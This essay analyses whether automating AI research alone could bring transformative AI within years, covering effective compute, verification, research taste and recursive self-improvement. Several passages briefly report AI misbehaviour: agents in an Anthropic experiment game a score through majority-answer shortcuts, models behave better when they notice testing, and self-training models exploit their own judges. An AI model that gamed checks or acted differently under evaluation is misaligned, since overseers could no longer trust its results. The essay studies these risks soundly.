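# Automating AI research as the only threshold needed for short timelines

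## The argument and the work it is about

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Some forecasters, and many people inside those companies, think this use of AI matters more than any other for predicting when AI will change the world. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, within years. They think AI only has to learn enough of one job, AI research, rather than every human job first. Faster research would then supply any skills AI still lacked, such as controlling robots or doing laboratory biology.

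In this argument, "AI research" means all the work of making AI systems more capable, both engineering and science. Much of the dispute is about what that work is like.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Its core is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers or more. Its developer first trains the network on an enormous amount of text, adjusting those numbers until the network predicts the text well. The developer then trains the resulting base model further. In one common method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in coding and mathematics, and the training reinforces the kinds of text that led to correct answers. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method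 with a number of the past year's gains in those two fields.

The main training run can take months, which is too slow for finding out whether an idea works, so researchers test ideas beforehand using little compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the process in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Researchers test an idea on small models, then extrapolate with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past runs that predict how performance changes as models and training grow. Promising ideas get larger tests to check that the gain wasn't noise before they go into the main run. Some very important ideas took little compute to test. For example, the first Transformer, which introduced the network design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips for a few days.

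Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure (the clusters of chips and the software that runs on them) and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead divides the work by skill in *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in his newsletter, Import AI. He picks out reproducing published results, chaining techniques together to solve a technical problem, and optimising AI systems themselves.

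Suppose a researcher suspects that a small change to the network would let it learn with less computation. Someone has to read what others have tried, write the code for the variant, get it running on the cluster and find out why it crashes. Someone then has to run it at several sizes against a well-tuned version of the old design and decide whether the difference is real. Finally, somebody senior has to decide whether to include the change in the large training run. Most of these steps are programming or close to it, but the last ones require judgment.

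ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a model of this process on the forum LessWrong, separates two things that the judgment has to get right. One is transfer: how much of a gain at small scale survives at large scale. The other is validity: whether the number that went up corresponds to anything of real value, such as a model that people find more useful. A company learns about transfer fairly quickly, by running the larger version. Validity is much harder to measure, and ronbodkin expects AI to improve at it more slowly for that reason.

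In AI research, "research taste" means skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading laboratory who spent months proposing experiments, which a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were already predictable. Such taste saves experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on testing ideas rather than on the final training run or serving customers.

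Anthropic compares the growth of AI's role to an ordinary career. A new employee gets a fully specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior employees choose the goals, such as what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its Claude models now handle the first two kinds of work well but still fall far short of people in choosing goals.

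### Effective compute

Each generation of models is better than the last because companies use more computation to train them and find methods that get more out of each unit of computation. Effective compute is the training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.

Say a company trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Two years later it trains another with ten times as many, 10²⁶, and in the meantime its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of capability with a tenth of the computation. The new model's effective compute is 10²⁶ × 10 = 10²⁷ operations, measured by the old methods. It should perform about as well as a model trained in the old way with a hundred times the original computation. (This is an idealisation, since a new method may help large models more than small ones.)

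The figures in the example match the trends that Aschenbrenner reported in the abstract of his 2024 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that computation and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, which combines to about tenfold a year. He separately counted gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks.

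AI that does AI research directly speeds up only one of the two factors, algorithmic progress. If it made algorithmic progress three times as fast while computation grew as before, efficiency would rise by 1.5 orders of magnitude a year and computation by the usual 0.5. Effective compute would then rise by two orders of magnitude a year instead of one, so AI progress would be twice as fast.

Some of the gain is also lost before that point, because uplift, or how many times faster people work with AI than without it, does not produce an equal speed-up in algorithmic progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that this is because researchers find the easiest ideas first and every new experiment draws on the same limited stock of chips. An engineer who writes code five times faster may therefore contribute to a much smaller speed-up in what AI can do.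 Confusing the two speed-ups is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject.

### The four premises

Writers put the case in different ways, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI research is a limited set of mostly digital tasks.
2. AI will soon do enough of those tasks.
3. When it does, AI progress will speed up a great deal.
4. The faster progress will supply the abilities that AI still lacks for a transformative effect.

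Aschenbrenner's version is the fullest of the well-known ones. "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research", he writes, in reply to people who doubt that AI will soon master robotics or laboratory biology. An AI researcher's job is to read the literature, think of ideas, write experiments, interpret the results and repeat, all on a computer. He adds that some of the biggest advances of the past decade were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output or fixing a bug. He then reaches premise 2 by extrapolation, and expects AI to match or pass the best human researchers at this job by the end of 2027.

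He supports premise 3 by counting copies. A company that has one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, and needs to train and brief only one. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers in 2024. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), whose authors include the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, makes the same comparison more cautiously, saying that thousands of people work on frontier AI today and that automation could add the equivalent of millions.

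Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of ten, fitting a decade of progress, five orders of magnitude, into a year. He does not expect a million times the labour to bring a million times the progress, because the automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than their human predecessors had. He regards this as the most important bottleneck. His argument therefore depends less on the enormous headcount than it seems to, and more on his judgment that automated researchers could get ten times as much out of the same chips by avoiding bugs, choosing experiments better and predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Part of his support is informal agreement from colleagues at AI laboratories that error-free, well-chosen experiments would save three to ten times the compute on most projects.

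Premise 4 connects a faster AI laboratory to the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to begin by closing any remaining gaps in AI's ability to do other desk work. He then turns to robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms that better AI researchers would solve. He allows a few years' delay for testing in the physical world and building the first robots. After that, the same AI systems would begin research in other sciences.

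The argument assumes that better algorithms can provide what is missing. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, thinks that in most fields outside coding the necessary data will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, someone could accept the first three premises and still expect long timelines.

### How much is "enough"

Premise 2 is slippery because "enough" can mean at least three different things, and they need different evidence.

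On the most modest reading, automating AI research means that AI writes, runs and repairs the code, while people keep choosing the ideas and judging the results. Anthropic argues that even this would produce compounding acceleration. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart. Between them, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does nearly all of that, each person can direct far more work.

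Aschenbrenner expects less from this stage. If AI takes over 70% of a job, he points out, the other 30% soon becomes the bottleneck. Even if the automated part took no time, the whole job would go only about 3.3 times faster. He guesses that an automated engineer with blind spots in other areas would speed up work by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

On a stronger reading, the threshold is automating all research labour, including research taste. AI then chooses the experiments as well as running them, and the size of the research staff depends on chips instead of hiring. Aschenbrenner places his tenfold speed-up at this level. Before that, he expected a period in which AI does more than 90% of the work and progress is at least three times as fast as before. Automating the rest would then take perhaps another year or two.

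The strongest reading describes a self-sustaining loop, which full automation does not guarantee. Each improvement makes the automated researchers more capable or more numerous, but it also uses up an idea, and the next may be harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. Aschenbrenner asks whether, after a tenfold gain, the next tenfold gain takes more or less than ten times the effort. Progress sustains itself if it takes less, but if it takes more, the burst eventually fades, though he thinks it could still cover several orders of magnitude first.

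Given that last possibility, short timelines do not strictly need a self-sustaining loop. A burst that fades would be enough if it went far enough to satisfy premise 4. Evidence for one reading also does not carry over to the next. Records showing that AI writes most of a company's code are evidence about coding alone, and offer little evidence about whether AI can pick the right experiment. Salvaggio argues similarly that code is a task that a program can check, and that progress on such tasks need not bring progress on the other things self-improvement requires.

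Writers define "recursive self-improvement" differently, so they can disagree about whether it has begun even when they agree on the facts. Some reserve the term for AI that builds its successors with little or no human involvement. Linch uses it for what is already happening, with people still in charge, and therefore writes that the world is in its "early-to-middle stages".

### From Good to *AI 2027*

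The argument goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

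The reasoning is close to a deduction, because Good's definition already includes skill at designing machines. But that definition also sets a very high threshold, since the machine has to beat everyone at everything. Good did foresee an earlier period in which people and machines working closely together would produce the best intellectual work. He expected the feedback from this work to be financial, with impressive results attracting large grants by about 1980.

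Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, later wrote of a "seed AI", a starting system whose ability to improve itself sets off the process. Aschenbrenner, who opens his chapter with Good's definition, shortened the timeline by setting the threshold at automating a single occupation. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company automates most of its research, reaches ten times the normal pace of progress and then builds a superhuman AI researcher, all before the end of 2027. They predicted that the impact over the following decade would exceed that of the industrial revolution. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at which experts disagreed about how far the automation could go.

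By late 2026, AI agents were routinely doing part of the work of AI research. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026), agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate that Anthropic's models have lately been improving at roughly twice their earlier pace, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Security Institute considers it uncertain how far and how fast the automation will go, and sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

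## Why AI research might be automated before most other work

One claim in the argument for short timelines is that AI will take over AI research while most other jobs still need people. The reasons for expecting this concern both the work itself and who would automate it. Some of them apply equally to much other office work, so they give little reason to expect AI research to be automated first.

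### Digital work with few outsiders

An AI system that can read files, type commands and start programs can carry out every step of a small experiment without a body. Its developer can also use it for this without a regulator's approval or a customer's agreement. CSET found that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them to the public.

But accountants and translators also work on computers, so the digital nature of AI research makes it a possible early target for automation without putting it ahead of other desk jobs. Some of the work also isn't digital. CSET points out that an AI company has to raise money, hire people, and buy and manage hardware.

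AI research may not stay free from regulation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources into safety work or new applications.

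### Automatic scoring

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a model a good score. It uses far more scores than human experts could give by hand, so it works best where a program can do the scoring. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a rule that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Ideally, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

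Some of the engineering in AI research fits this description almost perfectly. A kernel is the low-level code that tells a chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A program can confirm that a new kernel gives the right answer and then time it. Import AI notes that kernel design is unusually open to automation for this reason. For ordinary code, someone has to write good tests first, but after that each check takes little effort. The first stage of training a language model has its own score, the held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training.

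In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has recently solved hundreds of important problems, including one of the Millennium Prize problems. Most of this progress has been on precisely stated problems, and there is little evidence that AI can open up new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value new concepts more than settled conjectures, whereas AI companies want whatever makes training more efficient, even if no one can explain why it works.

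Cindy Wu objects that raising a score is the easier part, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that real progress in AI shows up on many measures at once. These include held-out loss, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

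This is a fair answer to the objection that no measures exist, but some of these measures are very slow. Each new attempt at the general relativity test would require training a model from scratch, so although the test has an objective answer, it doesn't meet Wei's requirement that a check take seconds.

An experiment at Anthropic illustrates both sides of the dispute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97.

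It helped that the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked. They also found ways to avoid the intended problem. On a set of mathematics questions, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no measurable improvement. They suspect this was partly because of how they had adapted the method.

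Agents can already do research very well when it is judged by a fixed score. But people chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score, and Wen and colleagues expect this kind of work to become the next bottleneck.

### Quick feedback and cheap failure

Each training run in that experiment took less than two hours, so the agents could learn from one idea before trying the next. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's study, draws on interviews in March 2024 with five researchers from leading AI companies. They said that the time it takes to write the code is usually what limits small experiments. If that is right, even AI that could only write code would let a laboratory test many more ideas.

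Failed attempts matter little in AI research. Wei's *AI research is a max-performance domain* gives the example of a researcher who has tens of failed projects a year and still succeeds by producing one seminal work every few years. In football, by contrast, a single mistake by a defender can lose the match. AI research therefore suits AI systems that are brilliant on some attempts and useless on others, since a company can run a hundred attempts and keep the best. But the company needs a reliable score to tell which attempt is best.

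Both advantages shrink as experiments get larger. One of the researchers in the Forethought interviews warned that some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make chatbots helpful, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2. If so, a laboratory that relied on small tests would have discarded it. Testing at full size avoids that error, but a large run occupies many chips for weeks or months, and a mistake in it is expensive.

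### Training data

Public code is plentiful, and much of it comes with tests and a history of corrections. Published papers describe methods and results in detail. AI companies can add private records of their staff writing code, running experiments and discussing what went wrong. CSET considers this a substantial advantage. Companies can easily collect data on how frontier AI research works, but may struggle to collect the equivalent for other industries.

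Training examples are scarcer at the frontier of AI research. An article from Forethought on data bottlenecks points out that every new paradigm starts without a body of examples. An AI system might match people at improving Transformers, which researchers have written about for years, but fall behind them on whatever design replaces the Transformer. AI could generate its own examples of the new technique, though this would take time and computation. Forethought concludes that having to do so would slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

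### The builders' own job

People who build AI know what a good AI researcher does and have strong reasons to want more of them. According to CSET, they understand their models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose tasks that the models handle well. They also naturally develop and test new models with AI research in mind, because it is the use they know best. One company employee at the CSET workshop was using AI to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for training future models.

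AI researchers also need little help from other professions. Patel reports a study that compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, neither of which requires outside experts.

AI companies openly say they want to automate their own research. OpenAI set a goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Import AI, the start-up Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Competition strengthens the motive, because a company that expects its rivals to speed up can't easily hold back.

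This is the best reason to expect AI research to be automated before other desk work that is just as easy to score. But it is only a reason to expect more effort, which doesn't guarantee success on the harder parts of the job. The same companies also earn their money by selling AI to everyone else, so they have a motive to automate other people's jobs.

### An engineer, a radiologist and an electrician

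Three occupations show how the features combine.

| Feature | Machine-learning engineer | Radiologist | Electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on a computer | Nearly all of it | Reading scans, but not procedures or talking to patients | Very little |
| Automatic score | Tests, running speed, held-out loss | Past scans with a confirmed diagnosis | Instruments test the circuit, but not all of the workmanship |
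| Feedback | Minutes or hours for a small experiment | Often weeks or months for a new patient | Minutes for a test, years for a hidden fault |
| Training data | Vast public code and company records | Many scans, mostly private | Few recordings of the physical work |
| Builders' position | Their own job | A market to sell to | A market to sell to, once robots are good enough |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Some chip time | Possibly a missed cancer | Possibly a shock or a fire |
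| Outside approval | Rarely | Medical regulators and hospitals | Licensing rules and inspectors |

AI can learn to read medical scans in much the same way as it learns to write code, because it can be graded on past scans with known diagnoses. The larger obstacles to automating radiologists come afterwards, when a hospital has to trust the system with patients and take responsibility for its mistakes. An AI company can skip most of that stage when it automates its own engineers, because it is the developer, employer and customer at once.

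The first obstacle to automating the electrician's job is the physical work. One of the researchers in Forethought's interviews said that a shortage of real-world data severely limits robotics. That limit may be easing. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose forecasts are more cautious than most in this debate, predicts in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Rewiring an old house is much harder, since every building is different and much of the wiring is hidden.

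The engineer comes out first on almost every row, but so would a web developer, except on the builders' position. The comparison therefore supports the claim that software work goes early much better than it supports a special place for AI research. (Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the order altogether, and expect broad automation of the economy to come first.)

### Coding and choosing what to study

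The engineer's column describes someone who writes and tests code. The job of deciding which line of research gets the company's chips for the next six months is also digital, needs no outside approval and interests the builders just as much. But nobody can score the decision until the research is finished, and even then nobody knows what the rejected options would have produced. A company makes few decisions of this size, so there is little data to learn from, and a bad one wastes months of computing power.

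As work moves from coding towards research judgment, it therefore tends to lose automatic scoring, quick feedback, plentiful data and failures that waste little, all at once. In January 2026 CSET knew of no benchmark for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy. Some participants at its workshop suspected that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to define and assess. If so, fast progress on them mostly means that AI will sooner reach the tasks that are harder to define and assess.

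Research judgment can also be scored, because a good research idea eventually leads to a better model. This supports the view that AI will learn research taste too, but the signal is late and noisy, so training on it should be slower than training on code.

### Capability research and alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many of the same companies do both alignment and capability research, with the same chips and programming tools, so comparing the two helps show how much scoring matters. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that automation will speed up alignment research much less than capability research. An automated researcher can try to raise a score in coding or mathematics, but properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard even to define. A model can also notice that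 it is being tested and behave better than usual. Given the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues' agents found, Lermen's further claim that a model can't fake high capability is too strong.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe much of alignment research as "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. They warn that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. A member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a company can test a doubtful capability idea by building it and looking at benchmarks or profits. The direct test of whether a far more capable system is aligned is to deploy it, and a failure could be catastrophic.

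None of this counts against short timelines, because the argument depends only on capability research going faster. But it does suggest that a company could automate capability research well before safety research.

The division isn't strict, however. Wen and colleagues gave their agents an alignment problem that could be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Their automated researchers significantly reduced ten of these failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that the experiment did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

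## Whether automating AI research requires, or yields, general intelligence

AI companies should be able to automate much of the engineering in AI research fairly early, because a program can score much of that work. But the argument for short timelines also depends on automating the rest of the research before AI can do almost everything else. Otherwise, AI research is no easier to automate than the whole economy. The argument also depends on automated research producing the abilities AI lacks, not just more of the ones it already has.

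Researchers disagree on whether recursive self-improvement would come before or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, considers self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead discusses it as a possible route from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

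The term AGI is vague, so *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* suggests a stricter standard, under which an AI must beat top experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. Its author thinks it very unclear how much even such an AI would accelerate AI research labour. General ability is therefore a poor measure of how much an AI would speed up research.

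### The case that the whole job needs general ability

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that full automation of research will come late. They think most research work is not abstract reasoning, which AI does well. They checked this against O*NET, a US survey of what people do in each occupation. It lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that six could be done with language, logic and mathematics alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and got a similar result.

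An AI that could do everything a researcher does would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with a team, keep a complicated project on course for a long time and run physical experiments. Erdil and Barnett think an AI with all those abilities could do most other jobs too, and that companies will have automated many of those jobs by the time one exists.

Their economic argument supports the same conclusion. By their estimate, public and private R&D have added about 0.4 percentage points a year to US productivity growth since 1988, roughly a fifth of labour productivity growth. The US also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Most of the value of AI should therefore come from ordinary work, and waves of job losses should come well before growth becomes explosive.

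These figures are about where AI will make money, and short timelines don't depend on that. A company can sell its models to the whole economy and still use them first on its own research, which CSET found companies often do. Medical scientists are also a poor comparison for AI researchers, whose work doesn't involve handling tissue samples.

Without the physical tasks, the objection is still serious, but it rests on planning, coordination and judgment over long projects. Daniel Paleka, in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, describes large research projects as full of "dark matter", work that fits no neat category. Vals AI's *RSI Index*, a benchmark of autonomous research tasks, treats self-improvement as "not a single skill" and covers designing networks and algorithms, obtaining and selecting data, designing evaluations, and the systems engineering that makes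 everything run. An AI that could do all of this unaided could presumably do most other desk jobs.

But AI companies need nobody else's approval to use a new model internally, so they could finish automating their research while most other employers were still starting, even if the same system could also do those employers' work.

The objection also doesn't establish when AI will become general. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil said he expected it to take about another thirty years for AI to be able to do literally everything people do remotely. Someone who expects general AI within three years can accept everything Erdil and Barnett say about the abilities needed to automate AI research and still have short timelines, but has to give up the claim that automating AI research is a much lower threshold than general intelligence.

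### What people can supply

The usual reply is that AI doesn't have to do the whole job. Paleka accepts that nobody knows how to train AI in research taste, but says AI can speed up researchers' work in the meantime. It can turn instructions into code, run experiments, check for bugs, spot anomalies in the data and alert researchers when a run goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and companies can train AI on them, if necessary by recording what their own staff type. Paleka concludes that testing whether AI can do research alone reveals little about how fast a laboratory's research is accelerating.

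*ZGCM-1* (2026), a Chinese open model for mathematics and online search, offers a rough picture of this division of labour. Nine of the project's main contributors rated how independently AI could work on 11 kinds of task. For experimentation and deployment, ratings reached the level at which AI plans and carries out the work within goals people set. For designing network architectures and learning algorithms, AI mostly followed procedures people specified, and no rater thought it could make important decisions without human approval. These are nine people's opinions of one project, and they concern autonomy rather than the quality of the work.

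How much the missing independence matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental and ideas as big as the Transformer are rare. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic adds that compute multipliers, which are methods that get more from the same computation, build on one another. For example, if ten modest improvements each made training 1.2 times as efficient and combined perfectly, training would become 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as efficient without any major new idea.

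The argument from incremental progress is a good answer to the claim that AI must first learn to make paradigm-shifting discoveries, but a weaker answer to the claim that someone has to choose among the small improvements. Anthropic supposes that people will spend most of their time setting directions, which it describes as a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is 5% and AI does everything else instantly, each person can direct 20 times as much work as before. But a senior researcher who already spends 80% of the week deciding what to try could direct only 1.25 times as much.

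The share may not stay at 5% either. Running twenty times as many experiments produces twenty times as many results for somebody to interpret. Anthropic has already found that code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff have far more ideas than it can pursue. It also considers the more optimistic possibility that taste is just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes.

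Partial automation could therefore still speed up progress despite Erdil and Barnett's objection, since people can provide the general ability. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the work people have to keep. The objection is harder to answer for a research loop that runs without people, because the AI must also supply the judgment, and an AI that can do that could probably do most desk work.

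### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. One aim is to contain the rising cost of developing models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). The levels below show what AI takes over at each stage, as described in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The right-hand column is an inference from those levels.

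| Level | What AI does | What AI would need to be good at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed | Coding and running experiments reliably |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | Working out why something failed and planning a remedy |
| 3 | Decides what to learn next | Predicting which data or practice will be worth the cost |
| 4 | Decides how to adapt after deployment | Learning from messy feedback without losing old abilities |
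| 5 | Redesigns the process of improvement | Judging research methods whose benefits may appear only in later models |

The tasks Paleka lists are mostly at level 1, with some diagnosis from level 2. Automating these tasks could make a company a good deal faster while people still made nearly all the important choices. From level 3 up, AI increasingly needs research taste.

The roadmap classifies 491 existing papers, with 75.4% at levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at level 5, the highest. The levels describe who controls the process, not how well it works or how many subjects it covers, so a small program that rewrites its own search method could qualify for level 5 without being able to do anything else. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem.

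At Level 5, the roadmap's top level, people may still set the objectives, protect the evaluations and veto releases. In Der Spiegel (2026), an interviewee named Yang sets a higher standard for a truly self-learning system. It would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the smaller tasks by itself, whereas people today still choose which part of the code to improve. An AI company could therefore reach Level 5, with a large speed-up, without having a system that meets Yang's standard.

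So an AI can be capable of autonomous self-improvement without having general intelligence. This helps the argument for short timelines, because AI might automate its own development while it is still bad at many other things. It also creates a problem for the argument, because the AI might remain bad at those things even after it has automated its development.

### Whether automated research could stop short

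*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes this possibility in detail. It argues that large language models are "sleepwalking": they respond to superficially similar problems from their training instead of the problem in front of them. Familiar signs are miscounting the letters in a word and giving the standard answer to a riddle whose wording has been changed. A particular error may disappear in the next model, but similar errors keep appearing.

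Such a model might still automate research within the current paradigm, the general approach of training large language models. Much of that research consists of trying variations on known techniques, and an AI system can score each attempt automatically and try again when one fails. After enough attempts, AI could quickly push language models to the limit of that approach. The post calls this outcome the "Sleepwalking Singularity". The resulting AI might complete familiar kinds of task that would take a person a thousand years, yet fail simple trick questions and be unable to come up with a new idea.

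Its author gave only a 5% probability to the more dramatic versions of this scenario and 80% to outcomes in which language models either fail to automate their own research or automate it with disappointing results. The remaining 15% went to models that already are, or will become, generally intelligent. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Thane Ruthenis similarly expected that no known way of improving models would be enough for AGI.

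AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle whether language models can innovate. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* predicted that AI could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent. It would count inventing category theory as the relevant kind of innovation, but not proving a precisely stated theorem. It acknowledges that it has no precise definition of innovation, which makes the claim that language models can't innovate hard to test.

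There is better evidence for the mechanism behind the worry. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that models can train themselves where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, but that self-training degrades elsewhere and models sometimes learn to exploit their own judges. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each spent six days improving the same base model, with equal budgets, and people then compared the resulting models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. The model with the best score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth in this comparison. This shows how a gain on something measurable can fail to carry over, though one mismatch can't show that self-improvement will stall.

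If current methods do run out, somebody has to find better ones. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that this needn't take long, and that the question is how much of a new paradigm AI needs. His list of landmark discoveries includes modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. If the missing piece is about as large as the last of these, then waiting for it is compatible with short timelines. (The shrinking gaps on such a list may partly reflect a habit of counting smaller steps the closer they are to the present.)

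Even according to the sleepwalking argument, ten years is an implausibly long wait for a better paradigm, and language models are expected to shorten it if they become very useful research assistants. How much they would help is uncertain. Faster coding lets researchers test more ideas, but it helps less when they have no idea what to test.

The argument may also not require general intelligence. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and an AI that could do a thousand years of familiar work in hours might transform the economy even if riddles still fooled it. The sleepwalking objection therefore defeats the claim that automating today's research guarantees AGI, but it does not rule out a burst of progress that either makes AI with uneven abilities transformative or helps researchers find the next paradigm.

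### Skills that depend on the outside world

A lack of data could stop the burst even if AI is good at inventing algorithms. Tom Reed worries that most fields outside coding will yield the necessary data only once AI is in use there, and this applies especially to physical work. The roadmap likewise predicts slower and more costly feedback in robotics, science and medicine than in coding.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tested a simple version of the loop in a simulated robot. The language model controlling the robot stayed fixed, but the agent could rewrite the text the model read. The improvements helped across tasks. One change to how the agent improves itself passed the selection test, but repeated runs didn't establish that it was better. The improved versions touched the table in two test episodes, which failed a safety criterion the researchers had set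 in advance. A system allowed to change its own model might do better, so the result mainly shows that this work is at an early stage.

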